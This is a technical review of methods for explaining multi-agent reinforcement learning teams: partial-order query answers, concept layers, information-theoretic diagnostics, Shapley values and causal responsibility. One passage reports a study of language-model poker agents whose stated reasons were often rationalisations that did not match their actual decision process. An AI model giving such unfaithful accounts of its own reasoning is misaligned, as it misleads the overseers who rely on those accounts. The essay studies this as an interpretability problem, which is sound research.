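| World (agents, tasks) | Training | "When": certain | "When": uncertain | "When": baseline | "What": certain | "What": uncertain | "What": baseline |
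|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | SEAC | 9 | 2 | 54 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Foraging (9, 9) | SEAC | 13 | 11 | 104 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Warehouse (4, 19) | SEAC | 0 | 153 | 267 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Pressure plate (7, 6) | SEAC | 8 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | IA2C | 5 | 5 | 45 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Foraging (5, 5) | IA2C | 14 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Warehouse (3, 4) | IA2C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
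| Pressure plate (7, 6) | IA2C | 8 | 3 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The "when" answers are much shorter than the baseline's in every case except the small warehouse, where both have two conditions. They took less than a second to compute. But 11 conditions for search and rescue, or 24 for the larger foraging team, are a lot to read during a mission. Some presumably repeat the question, as two did for task C.

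The "what" answers are longer than the baseline's in all eight cases, by one to ten tasks. Boggess and colleagues attribute the extra length to information about coordination and order that the baseline lacks, but some of it may come from pooling the runs. In both foraging problems, the certain list has as many entries as there are items remaining (eight of nine with SEAC and four of five with IA2C). An operator who asks what the team does after collecting one item would learn that it collects all the others.

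In the larger warehouse, the two lists have 20 entries between them, but only 18 deliveries remain once the queried one is excluded. At least two deliveries must therefore be on both lists, so the answer presents them as certain and uncertain at the same time. (The seven uncertain tasks in search and rescue with IA2C are also puzzling, because only six tasks remain. The program may have counted the queried task itself.)

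### The answer with 153 uncertain features

For the larger warehouse, the "when" answer contains 153 "may" conditions and no "must" conditions. The robots' independence contributes more to this than the "highly asynchronous execution" to which Boggess and colleagues attribute it.

The teams in search and rescue, foraging and pressure plate had no common clock either, but their "when" answers still contain 5 to 14 certain features. Agents in those worlds cooperate, and each joint task connects their logs. But warehouse robots can deliver alone, and if robots 1 and 2 never share a task, no diagram can show whether a delivery by robot 1 came before one by robot 2, however many such runs are simulated.

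Even then, the order of some deliveries is certain, because each robot's log records the order of its own. If the four robots make 5, 5, 5 and 4 deliveries, the order is known for 36 of the 171 pairs of deliveries, or 21%. The lack of certain features probably comes from combining the runs. Requests are random, so a delivery that robot 1 makes before the queried one in one run may be made by another robot in the next. If a feature counts as uncertain whenever its order is unknown in at least one run, 100 runs can easily leave no certain features.

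The number 153 is also too large to be a count of separate conditions, because there are only 19 deliveries and 76 ways to pair a robot with a delivery. Boggess and colleagues do not define the count precisely, but it could be this large if the formula has many alternatives and each feature is counted every time it appears. For example, nine alternatives with 17 features each would give 153.

Adding the simulator's step counter to each log would show the order of the deliveries. The answer would still not be very useful, because the simulator requests shelves at random and no particular delivery regularly comes first. A robot delivers a shelf because the simulator has requested it, and features that record only completed deliveries cannot capture this. Adding the feature "this shelf is on the request list" would probably help an operator more than knowing the order of the other 18 deliveries.

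The method's answer is better than the baseline's because it at least marks the order as unknown, but neither answer is usable. An explainer who gets an answer like this should instead give a short reply such as "No other delivery consistently comes first, and the order between robots is unknown."

### What "must" means

The statement "A must be completed before C" could mean three different things:

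- A came before C in every sampled run;
- A comes before C in every run that these policies can produce;
- the environment makes it impossible to do C before A.

The algorithm shows only that A came first in the sampled runs. This is some evidence of how the policies behave in other runs, but very little about the environment. Robot 2 may do A first because A is closer to where it starts. The tasks would then always come in the same order, even though neither depends on the other.

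In pressure plate, "must" can be literally true, since a doorway stays closed until the right agent stands on its plate. In foraging, the rules do not make one item depend on another, so an earlier item given as a "must" in the answer most likely describes how the policies usually behave.

A claim about other runs is better supported when there are more samples. If A came before C in all of 100 independent runs, exceptions could still make up as much as 3% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. If the claim is about robots 2 and 4 doing C together, only the runs in which they did so count. If there were only 20 of these, exceptions could make up as much as 14% of such runs. This matters in search and rescue, where all 100 diagrams were different and a given pair of robots may rarely have done a given task.

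Boggess and colleagues could reply that a "when" question is about the policies, not the world, since they define its purpose as finding the conditions necessary for the task "across multiple simulated executions". An operator who only wants to predict the team's behaviour can rely on a habit as well as on a physical constraint, as long as conditions stay the same. That reply works for prediction, but it fails when the operator wants to change something, such as skipping A to save time. Skipping A is harmless if it only happens to come first, but ends the mission if A clears the way to C.

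More runs help answer the question about the policies, particularly runs chosen to find exceptions. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues searched for behaviour that the samples had missed by restarting the team from promising states, but the 2026 algorithms have no such step. A developer with a simulator and a joint record could add one by using the 2023 method to check whether the team can do C and then A. If a restarted run shows that order, the word "must" in the explanation is wrong.

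An explainer has to intervene to answer the question about the environment, for example by removing A from the simulated map. If robots 2 and 4 still do C, they don't need A. If they fail, the map may be blocking them, or their policies may not work on a map that wasn't used in training. Sending two scripted robots directly to C would show which it is, because scripted robots don't use the learned policies. Without a simulator, someone who knows the site can often answer the question by looking at the map.

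### What "may" means

"B may need to be completed" is also ambiguous. In the algorithm, "may" means that the order of B and C within a run is unknown, but a reader could take it to mean that B came before C in some runs and not in others. If the engineer uses "may" whenever any run is uncertain, the sentence is the same whether the order is unknown in all 100 runs or in just one, with B known to come first in the other 99.

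The difference matters because the remedies differ. If the order of events is unknown, shared timestamps settle it. In the running example, they show that D finished five seconds after C, so "D may need to be completed" was a false alarm. Timestamps do not remove variation between runs. The explainer can only measure that variation, and more runs make the measurement more precise.

More runs can also remove a false "may", because a single run in which C is known to come before B shows that B is not always necessary. If each run has a 5% chance of showing this, 100 runs have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that does. This works only if the order is sometimes clear from the logs. When robots never share a task, as in the warehouse, the order of two robots' tasks is unknown without timestamps.

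An operator can understand "may" immediately, and it is better than guessing, because an explainer who forces the tasks into a single sequence has to invent an order. Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues (2011) make a similar argument about software in *Mining Temporal Invariants from Partially Ordered Logs*. They argue that a completely ordered log of a concurrent system must either exclude concurrency or capture only one possible interleaving of events. They instead search partially ordered logs for invariants, which here means statements about order that hold throughout the logs. "Invariant" is also a more accurate name than "requirement" for what the diagrams show about A and C.

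### Counts in place of "must" and "may"

Counting the order of pairs of tasks, as in a summary of many runs, also avoids most of these problems in query answers. Suppose robots 2 and 4 did C together in 80 of 100 runs, and the team also completed A, B and D in all 80. The answer could then be a small table:

| Task | Before C | After C | Order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 40 |
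| D | 0 | 20 | 60 |

A always came first, so it may be a requirement and is worth testing. B came first in at least 30 and at most 70 runs. C does not always need B or D, because the robots did C before B in 10 runs and before D in 20. The diagrams contain all this information, and the plan summaries in the 2026 user study already included observed frequencies, so adding them to query answers would take little work.

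A related measure comes from Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They learn short logical rules from an agent's recorded states and actions, and give each rule an activation rate:

activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rule implied it) / (times the agent took the action)

If a car slowed down 50 times, and the rule "slow down when another vehicle is close" applied in 40 of those cases, the rule's activation rate is 0.8. Veronese and colleagues tested their approach on an autonomous car at an intersection and on two multi-agent problems, including the multi-robot warehouse.

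The activation rate ignores cases in which the rule implies an action that the agent does not take. A rule that always implied slowing down would therefore score a perfect 1, because it would cover all 50 cases. The table above has the same limitation. A came before C in all 80 runs in which robots 2 and 4 did C. But if the team did A in all 100 runs, those two robots went on to do C together in only 80 of them. An operator who sees the team finish A and wants to know whether robots 2 and 4 will do C needs this second figure.

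## Explaining a decision by what the agent could observe

A robot's decision to turn left at a junction depends on what it had observed by then, so a list of completed tasks cannot explain it. The logs contain those observations, but the 2026 method of Boggess and colleagues keeps only the completed tasks. Someone explaining the decision from the logs can use facts in the agent's own history (local grounds) or facts about the whole situation (global grounds).

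### A reason the robot never had

Suppose a drone and a ground robot search a building in which the victim always lies at the end of the left-hand corridor. Each sees only one cell in every direction, and they exchange no messages. In most runs, the drone finds the victim before the ground robot reaches the junction and turns left. A method that works on joint states could produce the explanation "The robot turned left because the drone had found the victim."

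This explanation fits the data but is false. The ground robot's log contains only empty cells. Its policy turns left with probability π(left | h), where h is the robot's own history, and neither the victim nor the drone appears in h. If that probability is 0.9, it is still 0.9 when the victim is in the right-hand corridor, as long as the robot has seen the same cells. An operator who believed the explanation would expect the robot to turn right in that case, and might not send anyone else to that corridor.

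The soundness guarantee that Boggess and colleagues gave for their 2022 model does not rule out such an explanation, because it covers what the team did, not what each agent knew.

A fact can be a reason for an agent's decision only if it was in the agent's history at the time and the agent's action probabilities depend on it. The explainer can check the first condition in the log, and the second by running the trained policy on a history edited to remove the fact. For example, if the robot saw a fire ten steps earlier but turns left with probability 0.9 whether or not its history includes the fire, the fire is not a reason for turning left.

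Global facts are still useful. If the ground robot had seen the drone hovering in the left-hand corridor, the victim's position would have affected the robot's decision indirectly, and the explanation should cite the drone. The victim's usual position may also explain why training produced a policy that favours the left. An investigator also needs the global state to work out how the turn affected the result, as distinct from why the robot turned.

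### Concepts from local history

Local histories are long, and the networks that summarise them are hard to interpret. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) present ELV, a four-step method for building policies whose decisions pass through a layer of "concepts" that a person can inspect.

1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, updates the agent's history state from its new observation and last action.
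2. The history state feeds a set of concept slots, 16 by default. For each slot k, the network computes a vector cₖ⁺ for "present", a vector cₖ⁻ for "absent" and a probability pₖ that the concept is present. The slot's value is the mixture cₖ = pₖcₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ)cₖ⁻.
3. An encoder compresses the concepts of all agents into a latent variable z, a short vector that represents the overall situation. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the global state from z, which pushes the agents' concepts to carry information about it.
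4. Attention weights determine how much each concept counts. The weight αₖ depends on how well concept k matches z. The weight βₖ depends on how well pairs match z, where each pair joins concept k with a concept of another agent.

The value of action u for agent i is then

Qᵢ(u) = wᵤ · Σₖ (αₖ + βₖ)cₖ + bᵤ

where wᵤ and bᵤ are learned numbers, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Two further training terms make the concepts reconstruct the agent's own observation and reward the team for reaching situations whose next concepts are hard to predict.

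The readable layer did not reduce performance. When ELV used QMIX to combine the agents' values, it earned higher returns than ordinary QMIX in both foraging tasks that Sun and colleagues tried. On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, it won more than 90% of battles.

The slots start unlabelled. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched every part to one slot. For a map with three allied units and five enemies, this labelled 11 slots. They tested the labelled slots by fixing one at a time to "absent" or "present" and playing ten battles with each setting. When no slot was fixed, the team won all ten battles. The table shows seven of the 11 slots.

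| Label of the slot | Win rate, fixed to "absent" | Win rate, fixed to "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The policy clearly uses several of these slots, which is more than most explanations establish. The smaller effects are uncertain because a 90% win rate means one loss in ten battles.

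The evidence that the slots match their labels is weaker than the evidence that they influence the agents. The main evidence for one label is a single episode, in which an agent's "enemy 1" slot became less active as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died. But each slot is a vector of 16 numbers, so the 16 slots hold 256 numbers, four times as many as the 64-number history state they come from, and nothing restricts the "enemy 1" slot to information about enemy 1. The agents win fewer battles without that slot, which shows that its contents matter but not that they are only about enemy 1.

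### What ELV needs in training and execution

Training with ELV requires a central component such as QMIX. It also requires the global state at every step, because the decoder has to reconstruct that state. A team that learns from local data alone has neither. ELV also replaces part of each agent's network, so it cannot explain a team already trained another way.

What ELV needs during execution is less clear. Sun and colleagues present it as a method for decentralised execution, but their equations compute z from all agents' concepts, and βₖ also uses teammates' concepts. If the software follows the equations, every agent must receive its teammates' concepts at every step, which makes execution centralised. An explanation that cites a teammate's concept would be true of such a team but could not be true of robots that never exchange messages.

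In one of the main results, a foraging task with six agents on a 10-by-10 grid, ELV reached similar returns whether agents saw two, four or eight cells in each direction. A competing method did much worse with the two shorter ranges. Sun and colleagues credit the concept representation with handling limited local information. Pooling the agents' concepts would have the same effect, since six agents that each see a 5-by-5 area can together see most of the grid. Training a version in which each agent uses only its own concepts for both z and βₖ would show how much of the benefit is local.

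### Measuring what actions depend on

For policies without a concept layer, an explainer can measure statistically which information the actions depend on. Tessera and colleagues propose six diagnostics, one of which compares returns. The other five use mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

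Write Aʲ for agent j's action at step t, Oʲ for its current observation and τʲ for everything it observed and did before step t. The diagnostics are:

- Memory gap: J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward), where J is the average return. A feed-forward policy reacts only to the current observation.
- Observation relevance: I(Oʲ; Aʲ), how much the current observation reveals about the action.
- History relevance: I(Hʲ; Aʲ | Oʲ), how much the agent's memory Hʲ adds to the current observation.
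- Private-information flow from i to j: I(τⁱ, Oⁱ; Aʲ | τʲ, Oʲ), how much agent i's information adds to everything agent j has observed and done.
- Action coupling: I(Aⁱ; Aʲ | Oⁱ, Oʲ), how closely two simultaneous actions are related beyond what the current observations explain.
- Directed influence from i to j: the average over all steps of I(τⁱ; Aʲ | τʲ), how much agent i's past adds to agent j's past in predicting agent j's action.

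Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the relevant uncertainty about the action, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

A two-step run shows how directed influence works. At step 1, robot 1 sees a sign that points left or right with equal probability, and moves that way. Robot 2 waits where it cannot see the sign. At step 2, robot 2 sees where robot 1 went and follows. Neither robot has a past at step 1, so that step contributes 0 bits. At step 2, robot 2's own past leaves one bit of uncertainty about its move, and robot 1's past removes that uncertainty. Directed influence from robot 1 to robot 2 is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 bits per step, or 1 after division by the average uncertainty. Directed influence from robot 2 to robot 1 is 0, because robot 2's past contains only a wait.

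Now suppose robot 2 cannot see robot 1, but reaches the sign at step 2 and obeys it. The measure is again 0.5 bits, although robot 1 had no effect on robot 2. Tessera and colleagues treat a high value as evidence of "genuine causal influence" in their decision rule, but they also warn that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation. Making robot 1 disobey the sign would distinguish the two cases, because robot 2 would follow robot 1 in the first case but not in the second.

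### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues trained teams with two common algorithms, each with recurrent and feed-forward networks. They counted memory as helpful if the recurrent policies earned significantly higher returns and their history relevance exceeded a baseline computed from shuffled actions. For the other properties in the table, they required only an estimate above the shuffled baseline.

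| Suite | Memory helped | Private-information flow | Action coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-like battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (the same, with more variation) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot bodies shared between agents) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
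| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking, everything visible) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (cooking, some facts hidden) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), but this share depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Memory helped in all 15 particle and battle scenarios and in only one of the other 22. Without the five Overcooked layouts in which agents can see everything, the share would be 50%.

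The figure also depends on the algorithms. In some scenarios the recurrent networks earned much less than the feed-forward ones, which suggests they were harder to train, not that memory was useless. Memory gave no benefit in Hanabi, a standard test of reasoning about hidden information, and Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' failure to exploit memory.

The audit covered none of the four test worlds used to study decentralised explanation. Robots that see one cell in each direction seem likely to benefit from memory, but testing this would require training policies with and without memory in these worlds.

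Even then, the memory gap would describe a whole scenario rather than a single decision. A team may need memory to find the victim but not to decide whether to wait at a door. To examine one decision, the explainer can give the trained network the same current observation with different histories and compare the action probabilities.

### Must private-information flow be zero?

Private-information flow seems to be the ideal measure for a local explanation, because it asks whether a teammate's knowledge affected an agent's action. But for a policy that acts only on its own full history, the answer is always no. Such a policy picks Aʲ with probability πⱼ(Aʲ | τʲ, Oʲ). Once τʲ and Oʲ are known, agent i's history cannot change that probability, so

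I(τⁱ, Oⁱ; Aʲ | τʲ, Oʲ) = 0

This holds however well the agents coordinate. When robot 2 followed robot 1 in the example above, directed influence reached its maximum and private-information flow was 0, because robot 2's current observation already showed where robot 1 had gone. (The proof assumes that the agents draw their random numbers independently.)

Tessera and colleagues found positive estimates in 26 of 37 scenarios, using teams whose agents act on local information. In a particle task without explicit communication, they conclude that agents "condition on each other's private trajectories". Local policies cannot do this, because they can only respond to what they observe of their teammates.

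An incomplete history can make the estimate positive. Suppose both robots see a light at step 1, red or green with equal probability. Robot 1 then drives along a corridor of the same colour, while robot 2 waits until step 10 and turns left for red or right for green. If the explainer keeps only the last five steps of each log, robot 2's log doesn't show which way it will turn, but robot 1's log still shows the corridor's colour. The estimate is then one bit. With the full logs it is zero, because robot 2's own log includes the light's colour.

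Tessera and colleagues shorten the histories by representing a recurrent policy's past with the network's hidden state and a feed-forward policy's past with a window of recent steps. This alone should not matter, because a recurrent policy's action depends only on its hidden state and current observation, and a feed-forward policy's action depends only on its current observation. Private-information flow would still be zero with exact conditioning on those values.

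Estimation error is a more likely cause. The estimators compare situations that are similar but not identical. If two of robot 2's observations differ slightly, robot 1's observation can help to tell them apart and so seem to add information. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the estimators are biased. In their detailed results for one battle map, a feed-forward policy has an estimated history relevance of 0.07, although the true value is zero because the policy has no memory. A recurrent policy, which does have memory, scores 0.05 on the same map. The feed-forward policy's estimated private-information flow is 0.06, about the same size as the 0.07 error.

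The shuffled baseline does not remove this error, because shuffling an agent's actions breaks their link to the agent's own history as well as to its teammates' histories, leaving the estimator no link to misattribute to a teammate. A better baseline would keep every history and redraw each action from the probabilities the agent's policy gave at that step. True private-information flow would then be zero by construction, so any positive estimate would be error.

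The estimates still reflect differences between the scenarios: they showed private-information flow in one of five Overcooked V1 layouts and in nine of 11 V2 layouts, which hide information from some agents. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirming that the measure works. Estimation error could produce the same pattern, because a teammate's view can fill gaps in the estimate only if that view differs from the agent's own.

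A positive estimate is a reason for an explainer to check the data and the software. If it exceeds the better baseline, the cause may be a truncated log, an unlogged message, a shared random seed, several policy versions in one sample, or a simulator that blocks actions using facts the agent cannot see. The estimate does not justify writing "Robot 2 turned because of what robot 1 saw" unless the explainer can show how the information reached robot 2.

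### Stated reasons and logged evidence in language-model agents

Agents built on language models can state their reasons, which a robot's policy network cannot do. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements in poker. Before each move, a language model wrote its reasons and its intended action. It also kept a profile of each opponent, with ratings for traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers then used another language model and fixed rules to compare the stated reasons with the action and the state of the game.

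The audit estimated each player's chance of winning using only that player's own cards and the shared cards, and drew the opponents' hidden cards at random. A player could therefore have good reasons for a bet and still lose to a hand it could not see.

The language-model judge classed 31% of explanations as rationalisations before any shared cards were dealt and 61% after the first three. The fixed rules classed 15% and 27% as rationalisations at the same points. Both methods flagged more unfaithful explanations in the more complex situations, but the measured rate depends heavily on which method is used. Wang and colleagues also changed the ratings in the opponent profiles and nothing else. Changing one trait altered about a quarter of the actions, and the shifts were nearly 90% consistent with the expected direction. This is better evidence that a belief influenced a decision than the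 player's own account.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, rely on the log instead of asking the agent for reasons. They split the user's goal into requirements and record at every step whether the agent acts as if each requirement is settled, whether the agent's own notes or inputs support this, and whether outside results support it. If the agent acts as if a requirement is settled without either kind of evidence, the method labels this "ungrounded". If the agent does not act on available outside evidence, the label is "missed external evidence".

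The method correctly recovered an average of 82% of the entries in reports that a human annotator built from the same logs. A language model that filled in the same form in one attempt recovered 6%, under a strict rule that counted any discrepancy as an error. The method's score fell to 64% for an agent whose logs contained mostly internal reasoning and no explicit tool calls. Vineis and colleagues stress that the method can explain only what the log contains.

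The same check would work on a robot's log. Suppose robot 2 sees a fire in a corridor, leaves, and later drives back in without having observed that the fire is out. From the label "ungrounded", the operator would correctly learn that robot 2 had no evidence the corridor was safe. But the label would also imply that the robot treated the fire as out, when its policy may simply ignore fires. Running the policy with the fire deleted from its history would help distinguish the two cases. If the robot's action probabilities stay the same at every step, it was ignoring the fire.

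## Finding which agent's action caused an outcome

To find out whether an agent's action made a mission fail, an investigator has to compare the run with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently or had been absent. Even if robot 2 drove into a corridor without evidence that the fire was out, that decision may not have caused the failure. The mission might have failed anyway, or a teammate might have ruined it earlier.

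### Shapley values for agents

Suppose a rescue earns a reward of 1 and needs robot 1 together with either robot 2 or robot 3. Write v(S) for the reward that a group S of robots earns, so v is 1 for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for every other group. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a shared payout, gives agent i the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

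where n is the number of agents and the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. The weights correspond to letting the robots join one at a time in a random order. Each robot's share is the average amount by which the reward rises when it joins.

| Order of joining | Robot whose arrival makes the rescue possible |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
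| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Robot 1 therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and robots 2 and 3 get 1/6 each.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, used Shapley values to estimate how much each agent in a trained team contributed to the reward. An exact calculation covers every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so they sampled groups at random. They ran each sampled group with and without the agent and averaged the difference in reward. In a predator-prey game with three equally fast predators, the sampled values were within about 5% of the exact ones on average. In Harvest, where agents pick apples and must not strip the trees, 1,000 samples for each of five agents took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

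Their pseudocode doesn't specify how to draw the groups. If every group is equally likely, the rescue shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than the reward because they are Banzhaf values, a different measure from Shapley values. To get Shapley values, an engineer can first draw the size of the group and then its members.

An engineer also has to decide what "without the agent" means in a simulator. Heuillet and colleagues tried making the absent agent act at random, copy another agent's actions, or do nothing. In Harvest, the contribution values from doing nothing differed from those from copying by an average of 73 reward units, a large difference given that the whole team earns about 450. They prefer the do-nothing option because random movement does damage. But a motionless robot can block a doorway, and its teammates may never have met one in training, so part of the contribution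 credited to the agent may reflect its teammates' failure to cope with a motionless robot.

In one clearly useful result, the method gave one of six Harvest agents a value near zero, and the team's reward stayed at about 450 when Heuillet and colleagues removed that agent.

Shapley values average over many runs, so they cannot explain a single one, as Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose robot 2 parks in the doorway in one run and the others cannot reach the victim. The shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the largest belongs to robot 1, which did nothing wrong.

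The calculation needs a team score and usually a simulator, but no joint record. Local logs alone are not enough, though data from past missions can help if robots were sometimes absent. If the team succeeded in 80% of missions with robot 3 and 78% without it, robot 3 probably adds little, provided that its absences were unrelated to the missions' difficulty.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) also does not use the score. Its Intended Cooperation Value credits an agent when its action makes its teammates' policies more certain. If robot 1 opens a lock and robot 2's probabilities for left and down change from 50–50 to 90–10, robot 2's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. However, certainty is an unreliable sign of help, since a robot that boxes in a teammate may also leave it with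 one obvious action. The method needs neither rewards nor a critic, but applying it to finished runs requires the stored global states. An investigator with only robot 2's log and policy could see that it became more certain, but not necessarily which teammate was responsible.

### Replaying one run with the same luck

Rerunning the simulator with one action changed is not a fair test of that action, because chance events differ too. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, solve this by rewriting the Dec-POMDP as a structural causal model. In such a model, every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term:

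- state: Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)
- observations: Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U)
- information of agent i: Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U)
- action of agent i: Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U)

Each line has its own function g and noise U. The information state I contains whatever the agent's policy uses, such as its history. The noise values determine the entire run. To find out what would have happened if robot 2 had waited at step 5, the investigator replaces that one action, keeps all the noise the same and recomputes the rest of the run, with the teammates reacting according to their policies.

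Different models can fit the same data but disagree about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a door opens half the time, whichever of two buttons a robot presses. The robot presses the left button and the door opens. If one hidden coin toss decides whether both buttons work, the right button would have opened the door too. If the left button works on heads and the right one on tails, it would not have. Both models give each button a 50% success rate, so no number of runs can show which is correct. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models that excludes certain implausible answers, but this choice is an assumption, not something learned from data.

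Engineers who replay simulator runs from saved random seeds make such a choice implicitly. They should give each source of chance its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, an altered action that uses one extra number changes the random numbers used for everything after it.

### Three definitions of a cause

Even with a perfect replay, people can disagree about which action was the cause. The 2022 paper compares three definitions on two puzzles.

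In the backup puzzle, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and always uses the second if the water is not yet poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. In the antidote puzzle, a bodyguard puts an antidote into the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The antidote works only in the drink that contains the poison, so the victim dies.

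Under the but-for definition, a set of actions is a cause if changing them would have changed the outcome and no smaller set would have done so. The latest version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition also allows the investigator to keep some other actions as they actually were.

| Definition | Cause in the backup puzzle | Cause in the antidote puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Poisoning at the first chance and not poisoning at the second | Poisoning the wine |
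| Halpern and Pearl | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning the wine; separately, putting the antidote into the water |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning the wine |

The but-for definition lists "not poisoning" as part of the cause of a poisoning. Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids that, but it counts the bodyguard's choice of which drink to put the antidote in as a cause. This is because the antidote would have worked if the bodyguard had put it in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, even though the assassin would actually have poisoned the water instead.

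Triantafyllou and colleagues split a but-for set into the cause and its contingencies. An action belongs to the cause if the agent had the same information at that step in the real run and in the altered one. If the information differs, the action is a contingency, which is only a condition. In the backup puzzle, the assassin would have found unpoisoned water at the second chance, so the action taken there is a contingency. This method suits decentralised teams because it ties each agent's part in the cause to what that agent knew.

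Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the definitions disagree using a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. They analysed 250 games that the agents' team did not win. In six-round games, where the two agents take 12 actions in total, Halpern and Pearl's definition treated at least two contingencies as causes in half of the games, and the but-for definition treated at least three as causes. These counts measure disagreement with the new definition rather than error, because there is no independent standard for which definition was right in these games.

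### Lowering one's own responsibility

A common formula calculates an agent's degree of responsibility from the causes of an outcome. For each cause, it divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, then takes the highest result.

An agent can exploit this formula by having a backup plan, which lowers its responsibility score. If the assassin has no backup plan, the cause is one action with no contingency, so the assassin's responsibility is 1. With a backup plan, the contingency adds an action and the responsibility falls to 1/2, even though the assassin is more determined. A robot would also get a lower score if it would have blocked the doorway at step 6 had it not done so at step 5.

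Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore leave the agent's own contingency actions out of the total, which makes the score 1 in both cases. They also average over many causes instead of taking only the best one, with weights that the investigator chooses. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency, and most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the formula took more of this detail into account. Correcting the older definitions' causes also changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula. An operator probably learns more from "the team would have won if robot 2 had waited at step 5" than from "robot 2 was 40% responsible".

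### A cheaper search, and the missing noise

Finding every cause means testing every combination of altered actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search instead. On each branch, the search picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, and then either stops or adds another change. When a set of changes alters the outcome, the search drops all larger sets that contain it, because they cannot be minimal. It also spends more time on branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility.

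In a ten-round version of the card game Euchre, with at most four changes considered at a time, the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the tree search's advantage, because an exhaustive search may find the answer long before it finishes. In one setting, a simple search of the same tree took only about five times as many steps to reach the answer. Triantafyllou and Radanovic could also tell when their search had succeeded because they already knew the answer, which an investigator would not.

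A bigger obstacle is that nobody logs the noise behind a real run. Triantafyllou and Radanovic drew ten sets of noise that fitted each run and averaged the results. In three card games, more than 75% of searches came within 0.25 of the correct degree for both agents, though an error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that some runs would remain unresolved even with unlimited computing time.

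This approach needs a model of the environment, every agent's policy and a record of the whole run. With only local logs and policies, an investigator can still work out what else each robot might have done at a given step, and how likely each alternative was. The logs may also rule out some causes, since a task that started after the failure cannot have caused it. If the logs show only that a task finished after the failure, it remains a possible cause because it may already have been under way. A task that came before the failure is also only a possible cause, for the same reason that "must" in a query answer may describe a habit.

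### Effects that pass through teammates

An action can affect the outcome through the environment or through the way the team reacts. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two. Suppose robot 1 drove past some debris instead of clearing it, and the team scored 0. Replays give these scores:

| Debris | The team's later actions | Score |
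|---|---|---|
| Stays | As in the real run | 0 |
| Stays | As if robot 1 had cleared it | 2 |
| Cleared | As in the real run | 3 |
| Cleared | As if robot 1 had cleared it | 10 |

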